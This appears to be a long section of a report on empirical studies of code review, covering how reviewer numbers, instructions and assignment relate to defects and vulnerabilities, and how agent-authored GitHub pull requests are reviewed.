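Other studies looked at how thoroughly people reviewed code rather than how many reviewers there were. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues examined review coverage and participation in the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. They found more defects after release in components that more often went through review with low participation, according to *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2018).

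They cite two other studies with similar findings. Bavota and Russo found that changes with low participation were more likely to lead to later bug fixes, and Thongtanunam and colleagues found in an earlier study that files with fewer reviewers were more likely to be defective. This is the opposite of the Chromium result for vulnerabilities. Kononenko and colleagues (2015) also found a statistically significant link between the number of invited reviewers and whether reviews missed bugs. But such a link alone doesn't justify inviting more people, because difficult changes may both attract more invitations and hide more bugs.

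Review coverage is the simplest measure of thoroughness, but it is useful only if it varies. Chrome's developers have to review every change, so coverage should be close to 100% throughout the project and can't explain why some parts have more defects than others. Researchers have to look at what happened during each review.

Coverage also depends on whether people count code from libraries. Many projects took in Log4j as a library, for example. Suppose the online shop merges 2,000 new lines of its own in a month, all of them reviewed, and also updates a library. The update adds 8,000 new lines, and the library's developers reviewed 3,000 of them. The shop's own repository shows 100% coverage, but only half of the 10,000 new lines that customers now depend on were reviewed.

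A team that wants to know how much of its software has been reviewed would therefore also need its suppliers' review records. It would be safer in principle if the team read every update itself, but for most small teams this would take more time than they spend reviewing their own code.

### The attempt to repeat the results

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated McIntosh's analysis of two Qt releases using the original data, then applied the same method to Chrome. They left out the ITK results because only 24 ITK components had defects, which they thought too few for a meaningful statistical model.

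For each component, which was a directory of code, they tried to explain the number of defects that people reported after release. They included its size, how much of its code had changed and how many defects it had had before, along with several measures of review:

- **Self-approved changes:** only the author approved the change.
- **Changes without discussion:** nobody discussed the change before the merge.
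- **Rushed reviews:** the review ended faster than a rate of 200 lines an hour would allow.
- **Typical discussion length:** the usual number of comments, relative to the size of the changes.
- **Reviewer expertise:** how often the reviewer had previously written or reviewed changes to the same component.

These measures are more informative than a simple approval, but they are still rough. At 200 lines an hour, the 922-line pull request at Manji's company would need about 4.6 hours of review to avoid counting as rushed. A reviewer could leave it open for five hours, read it for ten minutes and still meet that threshold. Twenty comments about variable names also count for more than one that identifies a vulnerability.

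Krutauz and colleagues could not confirm that the review measures predicted defects. The apparent effects changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other measures were in the model. Removing the review measures only slightly reduced the variation in defects that the model explained, from about 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1. McIntosh, who discussed the results with them, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than traditional ones.

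The results for Chrome were just as unstable. In both projects, the amount of changed code and the number of earlier defects predicted later defects much more reliably.

The instability arises partly because many of the measures rise and fall together. Suppose components with many self-approved changes nearly always also have many undiscussed changes. Very few components are then high on one measure and low on the other. A regression estimates the link between each measure and defects while holding the others constant, but with so few of these components it can't reliably separate the two measures, and a small difference in the data may move the apparent effect from one to the other.

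When two measures are closely correlated, researchers usually remove one. Krutauz and colleagues did this for measures with a correlation of 0.7 or more, following McIntosh's method. But researchers may reasonably disagree about which measure to keep. For example, Krutauz and colleagues include earlier defects in their own formula but not in the one they give for McIntosh's Qt model.

### A missing direct link

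Krutauz and colleagues also used Bayesian networks to reduce their reliance on such choices. These networks are diagrams, estimated from the data, of which measures depend on which others. They can show a chain of relationships because defects don't have to be the single outcome that all the other measures explain.

The study found no direct link between the review measures and later defects, only indirect ones. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more defects. In another indirect link, components that needed more revisions during review had a larger share of their work done by occasional contributors, and these components had more defects.

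In the first chain, lack of discussion appears to be a sign of problems in the code rather than a cause of them, so a simple correlation between poor participation and defects is hard to interpret. A team that requires comments on every change might improve its participation figures without preventing any bugs.

But the lack of a direct link doesn't show that review is useless. Suppose a component has had the same careless reviewers for years. They missed some of its earlier defects and are still missing defects now. A model that holds earlier defects constant compares this component with others that have an equally bad history, so it may hide part of the harm of careless reviewing. Whether researchers should adjust for earlier defects depends on what caused them, which researchers can't determine from the counts alone.

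The studies also compared components within projects that already practised code review, so they can't show what would happen if Qt or Chrome stopped reviewing changes. If nearly every change gets a reasonable review, the remaining differences in participation may be too small to have a visible effect.

Davila and Nunes (2021) examined 139 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*. They found that in most surveys, the main benefit practitioners wanted from review was better code, meaning code that is easier to read and maintain. Finding defects came first in only one survey. If reviewers mostly discuss readability, a longer discussion needn't mean fewer bugs.

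Davila and Nunes identified 48 studies of review outcomes, 41 of which used open-source data. Companies may get different results, since their reviewers are colleagues with managers and deadlines. Chrome is partly an exception, because its code is public but paid Google developers do most of the work.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

McIntosh and Krutauz both studied defects in general, most of which an attacker can't use, so their results may not apply to vulnerabilities. In 2015, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities across five Chromium releases. Files with more bugs before a release were somewhat more likely to have vulnerabilities after it, but the link was weak. Relative to their size, the files with the most bugs were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities.

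Reviewers' knowledge might partly explain why the results of the Chromium study conflict with those of the studies of ordinary defects. Discussing a change may expose ordinary mistakes because most developers know how the program should behave, but an extra reviewer who knows nothing about attacks adds much less protection against a vulnerability. However, the studies also used different projects and measures, and confounding may have affected each of them differently, so it is too early to conclude that more reviewers help with bugs but not with vulnerabilities.

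### Invitations without a response

A project can invite several reviewers and still get little review. Ruangwan and colleagues studied 230,090 changes in four open-source projects that used the Gerrit review system. Between 16% and 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who did not respond, meaning that they gave neither a score nor a comment.

Their counts also make it possible to work out how many people a typical change involved and how often everybody stayed silent.

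| Project | Average number invited | Invitations without a response | Changes with at least one silent invitee | Changes where nobody invited responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 3.6 | 41% | 66% | About 13% |
| Qt | 3.1 | 23% | 47% | About 2% |
| OpenStack | 4.3 | 10% | 23% | About 1% |
| LibreOffice | 1.6 | 12% | 16% | About 7% |

The last column shows the failure that the volunteer's dilemma describes, which was fairly rare outside Android and LibreOffice. The figures include changes that the projects later abandoned, so they don't mean that 13% of Android's code went in without review.

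In all four projects, the number of people who didn't respond rose with the number invited. The correlation was strong in Android, Qt and LibreOffice and moderate in OpenStack. Ruangwan and colleagues concluded that inviting reviewers becomes a less efficient way to get people to take part as the number invited grows.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation. Suppose each person ignores 20% of invitations, however many others are invited. The chance that at least one person doesn't respond is 20% with one invitation, 49% with three and 67% with five. The average number who don't respond also rises, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1. Yet each additional invitation still brings an average of 0.8 responses, so inviting more people is no less efficient.

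The comparison between projects shows no clear sign of diffusion of responsibility either. OpenStack invited the most people per change and had the highest response rate, while LibreOffice invited the fewest and had a rate about as high. But these are only four projects with different customs, and OpenStack's rate might have been even higher if it had invited fewer people.

### Why people don't respond

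Ruangwan and colleagues considered several other explanations. Reviewers may have too much to do, or may prefer to help authors they know. They may not know the code well enough, or may be put off by a large change. In earlier interviews by Rigby and Storey, reviewers gave lack of time, other priorities and lack of interest as their main reasons.

To compare these explanations, Ruangwan and colleagues built models that predicted whether each invited person would respond. Models that used only the person's experience with the code and facts about the change did rather poorly. In OpenStack, given one person who responded and one who didn't, such a model correctly identified the one who responded 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding workload and past participation raised this to 86%.

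A person's past response rate was the best predictor of whether they would respond to an invitation in three of the four projects. In Android, people who had answered 89% of earlier invitations had more than eleven times the odds of responding of those who had answered 41%, with the other measures held at typical values. Experience of writing the code in question was the second-best predictor. Past response rate is useful for choosing whom to invite, but it explains little about why people don't respond, since someone with a low rate may be busy, uninterested or confident that others will do the work.

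The results for workload were mixed. In Android, people with 16 unanswered invitations had about 10% lower odds of responding than people with two. But people already taking part in 21 other reviews had about 20% higher odds of responding than those taking part in three. This is probably because the most active reviewers have many reviews in progress at any time, so a heavy workload partly identifies people who would usually respond anyway.

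The models included twelve measures but not the number of other people invited to the same review, so they couldn't test diffusion of responsibility, even though the researchers had the data to do so. A better test would compare how the same person responds to similar changes when invited alone and when invited with four colleagues.

Even that test would miss some of the lost effort, because someone who gives the highest score without opening the files counts as a participant. The test would also wrongly count someone as silent if they read a change carefully, found no problem and left no score.

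## Experiments on how much reviewers find

Researchers studying a repository can't tell which flaws a reviewer missed unless somebody finds them later. In experiments that use code with known flaws, they can directly estimate the probability that a reviewer will detect each one. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the instructions or the number of reviewers.

### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

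In 2013, Edmundson and five colleagues published an experiment in which 30 hired developers manually reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven.

The vulnerabilities were of three types. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and the program runs it. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code into a page, and other visitors' browsers run it. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend.

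The result, that none of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, is not as bad as it sounds. If each developer had a 50% chance of finding each vulnerability, independently of the others, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, and most groups of 30 would include nobody who did. With an 80% chance, about one developer in five would find all seven. So either the typical developer's chance was well below 80%, or at least one of the vulnerabilities was much harder to find than the rest.

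A team could still find all seven vulnerabilities by combining several reviews. Under the detection formula, n independent reviewers find all seven with probability (1 − (1 − p)^n)^7. If p is 30% for every vulnerability, ten reviewers find them all 82% of the time, and it takes 14 to reach 95%. If p is only 5% for one of the seven, reaching 95% takes almost 60 reviewers. These figures are illustrations, not results from the experiment, but they show why finding every vulnerability takes many more reviewers than finding most of them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) cites Edmundson and colleagues for the view that manual review may be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

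More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between reviewers may have come from how readily they reported suspicions. Adding reviewers is therefore likely to produce more false alarms as well as more discoveries.

### What a warning changed

Reviewers can miss a vulnerability because they aren't looking for one or because they don't recognize it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these causes in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. They asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, without mentioning security at first.

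Each participant received one of two versions of the program at random, each with a flaw caused by trusting input without checking it. One version put an employee's ID straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. The other didn't check how many extra days of holiday an employee wanted to buy, so somebody who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

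| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

More than half of the participants missed the vulnerability at first, and 41% never found it. The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the negative number. SQL injection is a textbook attack, so many reviewers probably knew about it and only needed a reminder. The negative number matches no textbook attack, so reviewers had to imagine what a dishonest employee might type.

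Everyone who looked again had also received the warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries could have come from a second reading alone. But the code also contained an ordinary bug, and nobody who missed it the first time found it the second time. So rereading alone probably didn't help much, although people who had just heard about a vulnerability may not have been looking for ordinary bugs.

Eight people who missed the negative number said they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer at work might also find one problem and feel the job is done. The data don't show that this was common in the experiment, since finding the bug had no statistically significant link with whether people found the vulnerability.

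### Instructions, checklists and extra reviewers

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test by giving different people different instructions from the start. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote sensitive details about the user to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

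The researchers gave one group no instructions about security and asked the other three to look for security problems. They also gave two of those three groups a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to the code change, and the other had seven, all chosen to fit the change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
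| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference, but neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement. Across both flaws, reviewers without the instruction found 12% and instructed reviewers found 54%, about four and a half times as many. The researchers describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

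If reviewers miss flaws independently, it would take about four uninstructed reviewers to match one instructed reviewer on the MD5 flaw, and about 20 on the logging flaw. The second estimate is very uncertain, because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found the logging flaw. If the true rate were 10%, six would be enough. Both estimates could also be too low, because uninstructed reviewers who all concentrate on readability tend to miss the same flaws.

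Extra reviewers could still be useful once everyone has the instruction. Two instructed reviewers who miss flaws independently would find the logging flaw 71% of the time, compared with 46% for one. But a team that can choose between them should start with the instruction, because it takes only one sentence, while a second review takes another person's time.

Developers may need the reminder because they don't normally look for security problems. In a survey, Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners which issues they focused on during review, and only nine mentioned security. When the researchers then raised the subject, 111 said they *always* considered it. The experiments suggest that many reviewers don't look for security problems unless somebody asks, though some respondents may have left security out of their first answer because it seemed too obvious to mention.

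Instructions can't make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge. The most common explanation among instructed reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw was that they didn't know enough to recognize it. The one uninstructed reviewer who found the logging flaw worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

Specific knowledge of this kind seems to matter more than years in the job. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities while writing it, were more likely to find the flaw in the first review. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. Two security engineers also tried the task during preparations for the 2022 experiment, and each found both vulnerabilities. Two people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the Chromium finding about experienced reviewers.

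Three uninstructed reviewers said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although the reviewers gave these reasons only after learning what they had missed, and may partly have been excusing themselves.

The percentages may not carry over to ordinary work. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 didn't finish it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in code review. They were also reading unfamiliar code that nobody would ever use. An instruction shown before every review might also lose its effect after a few weeks, or lead to more false alarms. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

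### Pooled reviews and real teams

The participants in these experiments all worked alone. A researcher can still pair them up afterwards and count a flaw as found if either person reported it. This pooling shows how much two people's findings overlap, but it can't reveal social loafing, because neither person knew about the other.

To detect loafing, researchers need reviewers who know they have colleagues. In a hypothetical experiment, people working alone each find 40% of the flaws in some code. If their misses were independent, pairs would find 64%. Pooling the separate reviews in pairs gives 58%, which is 6 percentage points lower because the reviewers share blind spots. New pairs who are told they are reviewing together find only 50%. The further loss of 8 points comes from something about working as a pair.

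Pairs may find fewer flaws than expected for reasons other than loafing. One member might talk the other out of reporting a real flaw, or they might divide the code and each read only half. Researchers can narrow down the cause by recording what each person finds before the pair talks. If people with a partner have already found less by then than people working alone, they have read less of the code or read it less carefully.

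Pooling can also overstate how much extra reviewers would help at work. Researchers usually pair strangers, while real reviewers often come from the same team and have learned the same habits. The detection formula fits pooled reviews by strangers fairly well, but approval rules apply to colleagues who know about each other.

### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) studied real teams of different sizes at the telecommunications company Lucent. The group was writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Over 18 months, it carried out 88 inspections of new code, usually about 300 lines at a time.

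For each inspection, a researcher randomly chose the number of reviewers and who they would be, drawing mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer first read the code alone and wrote down every suspected defect. The reviewers then met with the code's author, went through the code together and agreed on a list of defects. Some code went to a single team of one, two or four reviewers, and some went to two separate teams of one or two reviewers, each with its own meeting.

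Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but the researchers found no significant difference between teams of two and teams of four. Because four reviewers used more working hours, the researchers suggested that Lucent could save a lot of effort by cutting its usual team from four to two. Their result is consistent with Robert Glass's claim that the number of useful reviewers peaks at two to four.

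The comparison with single reviewers is based on only seven inspections. Because the compiler was a real product with a deadline, the researchers had agreed to stop using any arrangement that performed badly, and they dropped single reviewers early. This was sensible for Lucent, but it makes the estimate of how much the second reviewer added rather uncertain.

Finding no significant difference between teams of two and four also doesn't show that they were equally good. There were 26 inspections by a single team of two and 13 by a team of four. At the median rate, an inspection of 300 lines found only about four real defects, so one unusually carelessly written piece of code could noticeably change a group's results. The researchers' simulations suggested that as few as five inspections per arrangement could detect a fairly small difference in the share of defects found, but this depended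 heavily on how much the pieces of code varied.

In a follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) found that differences among reviewers, code authors and pieces of code explained far more of the variation in defects found than the number of reviewers or teams did. They concluded that better techniques for finding defects would improve inspections more than reorganizing teams would. This is consistent with the later experiments on security instructions, where changing what reviewers looked for had a very large effect.

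Only 13% of the issues the Lucent reviewers noted while reading alone turned out to be real defects in the program's behaviour. Many of the others concerned style or readability, and about half needed no change. Counting comments, as many repository studies do, would therefore have been a poor way to measure how many defects these reviewers found.

### Did reviewers in larger teams read less carefully?

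Porter and colleagues could check whether people in larger teams found less on their own, because each reviewer listed suspected defects before the meeting. Individual reviewers found about as many defects per line in teams of four as in teams of two.

This is some of the most direct evidence on loafing in code review, and it goes against the most pessimistic model, total effort. In that model, individual results would fall by almost half between a team of two and a team of four, and the researchers might well have noticed a drop that large.

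But the conditions at Lucent discouraged loafing. Reviewers handed in written lists and then discussed the code in front of their colleagues, so someone who hadn't prepared risked embarrassment. A researcher also attended 125 of the 130 meetings. A GitHub approval requires neither a written list nor a meeting.

The comparison also covers only teams of two and four, with no one reviewing alone. It would miss a drop in effort that occurs once people have teammates but doesn't increase with team size, as in Hillenbrand and colleagues' online workplace.

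The trial also found no significant difference in total defects between pairs and teams of four, which is puzzling because reviewers in the same team seldom found the same defects. In a typical inspection, there was no overlap at all. If four reviewers each found as many defects as a member of a pair, they should have brought nearly twice as many to the meeting. Teams first found about 30% of all defects in the meetings. So if a pair brought seven defects and found three more in the meeting, four reviewers should have brought about 14 and ended up with about 17 instead of 10.

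Porter and colleagues suggested that larger teams lost some real defects in discussion. A reviewer might give up a correct objection when three colleagues disagree. Meetings of four did reject a larger share of the reviewers' suspicions than meetings of two. But most suspicions weren't real defects, so rejecting them was usually right, and defects lost this way seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. Chance differences between the pieces of code probably explain some of it.

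The inspections by two separate teams are just as hard to interpret. Two pairs working separately did not find significantly more defects than one pair, although the two pairs hardly ever found the same ones. If we take this at face value, each pair found only about half as many defects as a pair inspecting code alone. Reviewers may have relaxed because another team was going to check the same code, but the result could also be due to chance differences in the code, since only 15 inspections used two pairs without repairs in between.

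The trial therefore found no clear sign of loafing among individual reviewers and a possible hint of it between teams. Neither result is strong enough to establish how colleagues behave under an approval rule, where much less of each person's work is visible.

### Naming one reviewer at Meta

A much larger trial at Meta tested what happens when reviewers share responsibility and nobody in particular has the job. Programmers there can send a change to a whole team instead of a named person, and one reviewer's acceptance is enough. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that these changes were waiting longer because each team member expected somebody else to respond.

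In a spring 2023 experiment at Meta, researchers randomly divided 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When authors in one group sent a change only to a team, Meta's software also assigned it to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. In the other group, only the team received the change.

Naming a reviewer cut the average time in review by 11.6%. This counts the time a change spends waiting for review or under review, but not the time its author spends revising it. The time reviewers spent looking at each change didn't differ significantly between the groups. Meta then introduced the feature for every change that authors sent only to a team.

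This is good evidence that shared responsibility slows review. It is stronger evidence than the records of invited reviewers who didn't respond, because random assignment rules out the possibility that authors sent harder changes to teams. It also supports naming one person as a solution to the volunteer's dilemma.

The bystander effect isn't the only possible explanation, however. The software favoured people who knew the author's earlier work and had received many review assignments, so it may have picked somebody who was especially likely to review the change quickly. A personal notification is also harder to overlook than one addressed to a team, even for someone who feels fully responsible.

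An earlier trial at Meta makes the choice of person a less likely explanation. On 82,000 changes, Rigby and colleagues compared an old recommendation system with a new one that predicted much better who would carry out the review. Time in review didn't change significantly, so better suggestions apparently didn't speed up reviews the way assigning the job to one person did. But authors could ignore the suggestions in the earlier trial, so the two trials aren't strictly comparable.

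One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work. The researchers checked changes that already had an individual reviewer and found that they did not spend significantly longer in review. The faster reviews therefore don't seem to have delayed those changes, at least not detectably.

The trial provides less evidence about the quality of review. The researchers measured the time spent on a change by how long reviewers had its page open, mainly to check that they weren't rushing. But somebody can keep a page open while answering messages, and two people can read the same lines for ten minutes with very different results. The researchers didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed, so a named reviewer might have read more carefully, less carefully or the same as before.

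### Reviewers who expect a second approval

None of these experiments directly tested whether reviewers read less closely when they know that a colleague must also approve the change. In the studies with planted vulnerabilities, people worked alone. The Lucent trial made each reviewer's contribution visible. The Meta trial measured time rather than missed flaws, and its reviewers were deciding whether to pick up a change that nobody had yet reviewed.

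A suitable experiment would give every reviewer the same code change, containing a planted vulnerability. The researchers would tell one group that nobody else will check the code, tell a second that a colleague must also approve it, and show a third that a colleague has already approved it. Everyone would review separately, so any difference between the groups in how many reviewers find the vulnerability would come from what they believed about their colleagues.

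Suppose reviewers who think they are alone find the vulnerability 50% of the time, and those who expect a second approval find it 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group. Together, the two groups would have more than five times as many participants as either of the experiments by Braz and her colleagues, although planting several flaws in each change would reduce the number needed.

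The second reviewer would still be of some use after a drop of that size. The experiment would show how much of the expected benefit the team loses and whether seeing an earlier approval increases the loss.

A company could test reviewers under conditions closer to normal work by planting harmless versions of known flaws in a few real changes and blocking those changes from release. It could tell its developers that this would happen sometime during the year, but not when.

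## Records of how AI-generated code is reviewed

GitHub's records show who commented on an agent-authored pull request, who approved it and how soon it was merged. Studies of these records seem to conflict. One found that projects were reviewing more of their agents' changes, while another found that individual reviewers were approving more and commenting less. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things as reviews.

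### Changes with no recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the pull requests that did have a review, 58.8% had reviews only from AI systems, 10.1% only from people and 31.1% from both. (The paper's text gives 40.3% for the last group, but the counts in its table give 31.1%.)

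The researchers counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments. They could not distinguish a change that nobody reviewed from one that a colleague read in full and approved without commenting, so the true share of unreviewed changes is probably lower than 61.4%.

The figure also depends heavily on which projects are counted. The researchers could compare 9,616 of the agent pull requests with human-authored ones in the same repositories. Of those agent pull requests, 28.9% had no recorded review, compared with about 74% in the remaining repositories. Some of the remaining repositories may belong to one person with no colleague to review the code.

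| Who reviewed the change | Agent-authored (9,616) | Human-authored (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as far as the record shows | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI systems | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **At least one person** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

Within the same repositories, people took part in almost the same share of reviews whether an agent or a person had written the code. But among changes with any recorded review, 8.1% of the agents' changes had only human reviewers, compared with 25.2% of the changes written by people.

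Many of the comments people write in reviews of agents' work are commands to an agent rather than judgments of the code. Excluding those commands and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-authored changes and 74 per 100 human-authored ones. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

*On Autopilot?* (2026) also reports that most pull requests that developers made with AI help closed without an explicit review. Among these, changes from developers with little ownership of a project's code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. This is worrying if the developers with little ownership know the code less well, since newcomers' changes to the Apache web server carried more risk. But developers with little ownership may have taken on easier tasks.

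### Reviews by AI systems alone

An AI review of an agent's change is less useful if the reviewer tends to miss the same flaws as the author. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. In 928 of them, an AI reviewer made the first comment on agent-generated code, and in 94% of those cases the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code.

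The sample is small, though, and includes only projects where AI systems had reviewed at least 100 pull requests, so self-review may be more or less common elsewhere.

Developers also adopted a smaller share of the code suggestions from AI reviewers (16.6%) than of those from people (56.5%). Nearly all of the AI suggestions concerned human-written code. Many of them may have been poor, or developers may have ignored good ones. At least 85% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. A project can therefore have AI review every change while its developers respond to few of the reviews.

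### Is the person who invoked the agent a reviewer?

The developer who invokes an agent often also reviews the code it produces. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count the agent as the author, which makes her reading an independent review, or as her tool, which means she is checking her own work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this choice matters. The researchers examined merged pull requests in public GitHub projects, calculated percentages for each project and averaged them across projects. In this table, the author is the person who wrote the code or invoked the agent.

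| People who took part in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent-authored changes that received independent review is 65.5% if the invoker counts as a reviewer (the last three rows) and 25.4% if she counts as the author (the last two rows). The share for human-authored changes is 48.0% either way. Independent review is therefore either more common for agents' code than for humans' code or about half as common, depending on how the invoker is counted.

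When judging whether a second person checked a change, it is better to count the person who asked the AI for it as the author. She may read the code with fresh eyes because she didn't write it, but she also wants the feature finished. If she forgot that customers can choose their own file names when she asked for the photo upload, she will probably forget it again when she reads the code.

Counting her as the author still doesn't make the two columns fully comparable. A person who writes a change and merges it without review has at least worked through the code, while an agent's unreviewed change may be one that nobody has read. The rates in the first row of the table are similar, but the agents' changes may have received much less human attention.

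Agarwal and colleagues also reached a more favourable result from the same data by looking at each project one month at a time and leaving out agent-authored changes that nobody had reviewed. In roughly half of these project-months, every remaining change had involved somebody besides the invoker. This result is accurate, but it excludes the changes with the least review.

### Review coverage over time

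Agarwal and colleagues also found that people quickly began reviewing a larger share of agents' work. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-authored changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-authored changes. The share of projects that merged *all* of their agents' changes without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

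The 12% differs from the 34.5% in the table above because the table covers the whole period and gives each project equal weight. Suppose one project reviews all of its 900 changes and another reviews none of its 100. Overall, 10% of changes have no review, but the average of the two projects' rates is 50%. The overall rate is more useful for estimating how much unreviewed code people merge, while the average describes projects better.

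Most of the improvement came from projects reviewing changes they would previously have merged unchecked, rather than from more people joining each review. Agarwal and colleagues count even a comment from the invoker as human review. The fall from over 50% to 12% is therefore good evidence that people stopped ignoring agents' changes, but much weaker evidence that the invokers' colleagues began to check them.

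Projects also seem to have been selective about which changes they reviewed. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Being selective is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the unreviewed changes are less risky.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, used a stricter definition of review, counting a merged pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review. Their data come from open-source AI projects at 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

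About 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use had such a review, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use. But the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that it came mainly from people who submitted many changes. The rate was lowest, often well under half, for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter.

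Comments became much sparser even though coverage held up. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for those without. AI use is hard to detect, so the pull requests without detected AI use probably include some AI-generated code.

Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. However, the typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code. If a reviewer writes four comments on a 200-line change, her rate is 20 comments per thousand lines. If the next change has 500 lines and she writes four again, her rate drops to 8, even if she spends more time on it. Each line still gets less discussion, which matters if flaws are as common per line as they were.

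### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests during a seven-month period in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between people's earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

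The change wasn't universal. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers get used to approving agents' code and inspect it less. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The pull requests did not get smaller. Approval rates for human-authored changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

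But the agents' code may have improved, and the researchers didn't measure its quality. Suppose a reviewer writes two comments on every change with a problem and approves the rest without comment. If the share of changes with problems falls from 50% to 40%, her comments fall from 1.0 to 0.8 per review and her approvals rise by 10 percentage points, although she reads just as carefully. Reviewers whose approvals rose most would also show the largest drop in comments. Better code would also explain the contrast with human-authored changes, so we can't tell from the study how much of the shift is habituation.

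The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time before reviewers started reading, so it doesn't show that they read for longer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) confirms the rise in approvals, but it uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so it isn't an independent replication. It found mixed evidence of habituation in the wording of reviews.

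Agarwal and colleagues describe their finding of better coverage as the opposite of this one, but both could be correct. Agarwal's group counted how many merged changes had any human review, while Yu's group looked at what people did during reviews. A project could start reviewing every agent-authored change while each reviewer read less carefully, perhaps because they now had so many to review.

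### Longer conversations about agents' code

Zhong and colleagues found that conversations in which a person reviewed agent-generated code had 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code. We might expect the opposite if reviewers were paying less attention to agents' code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

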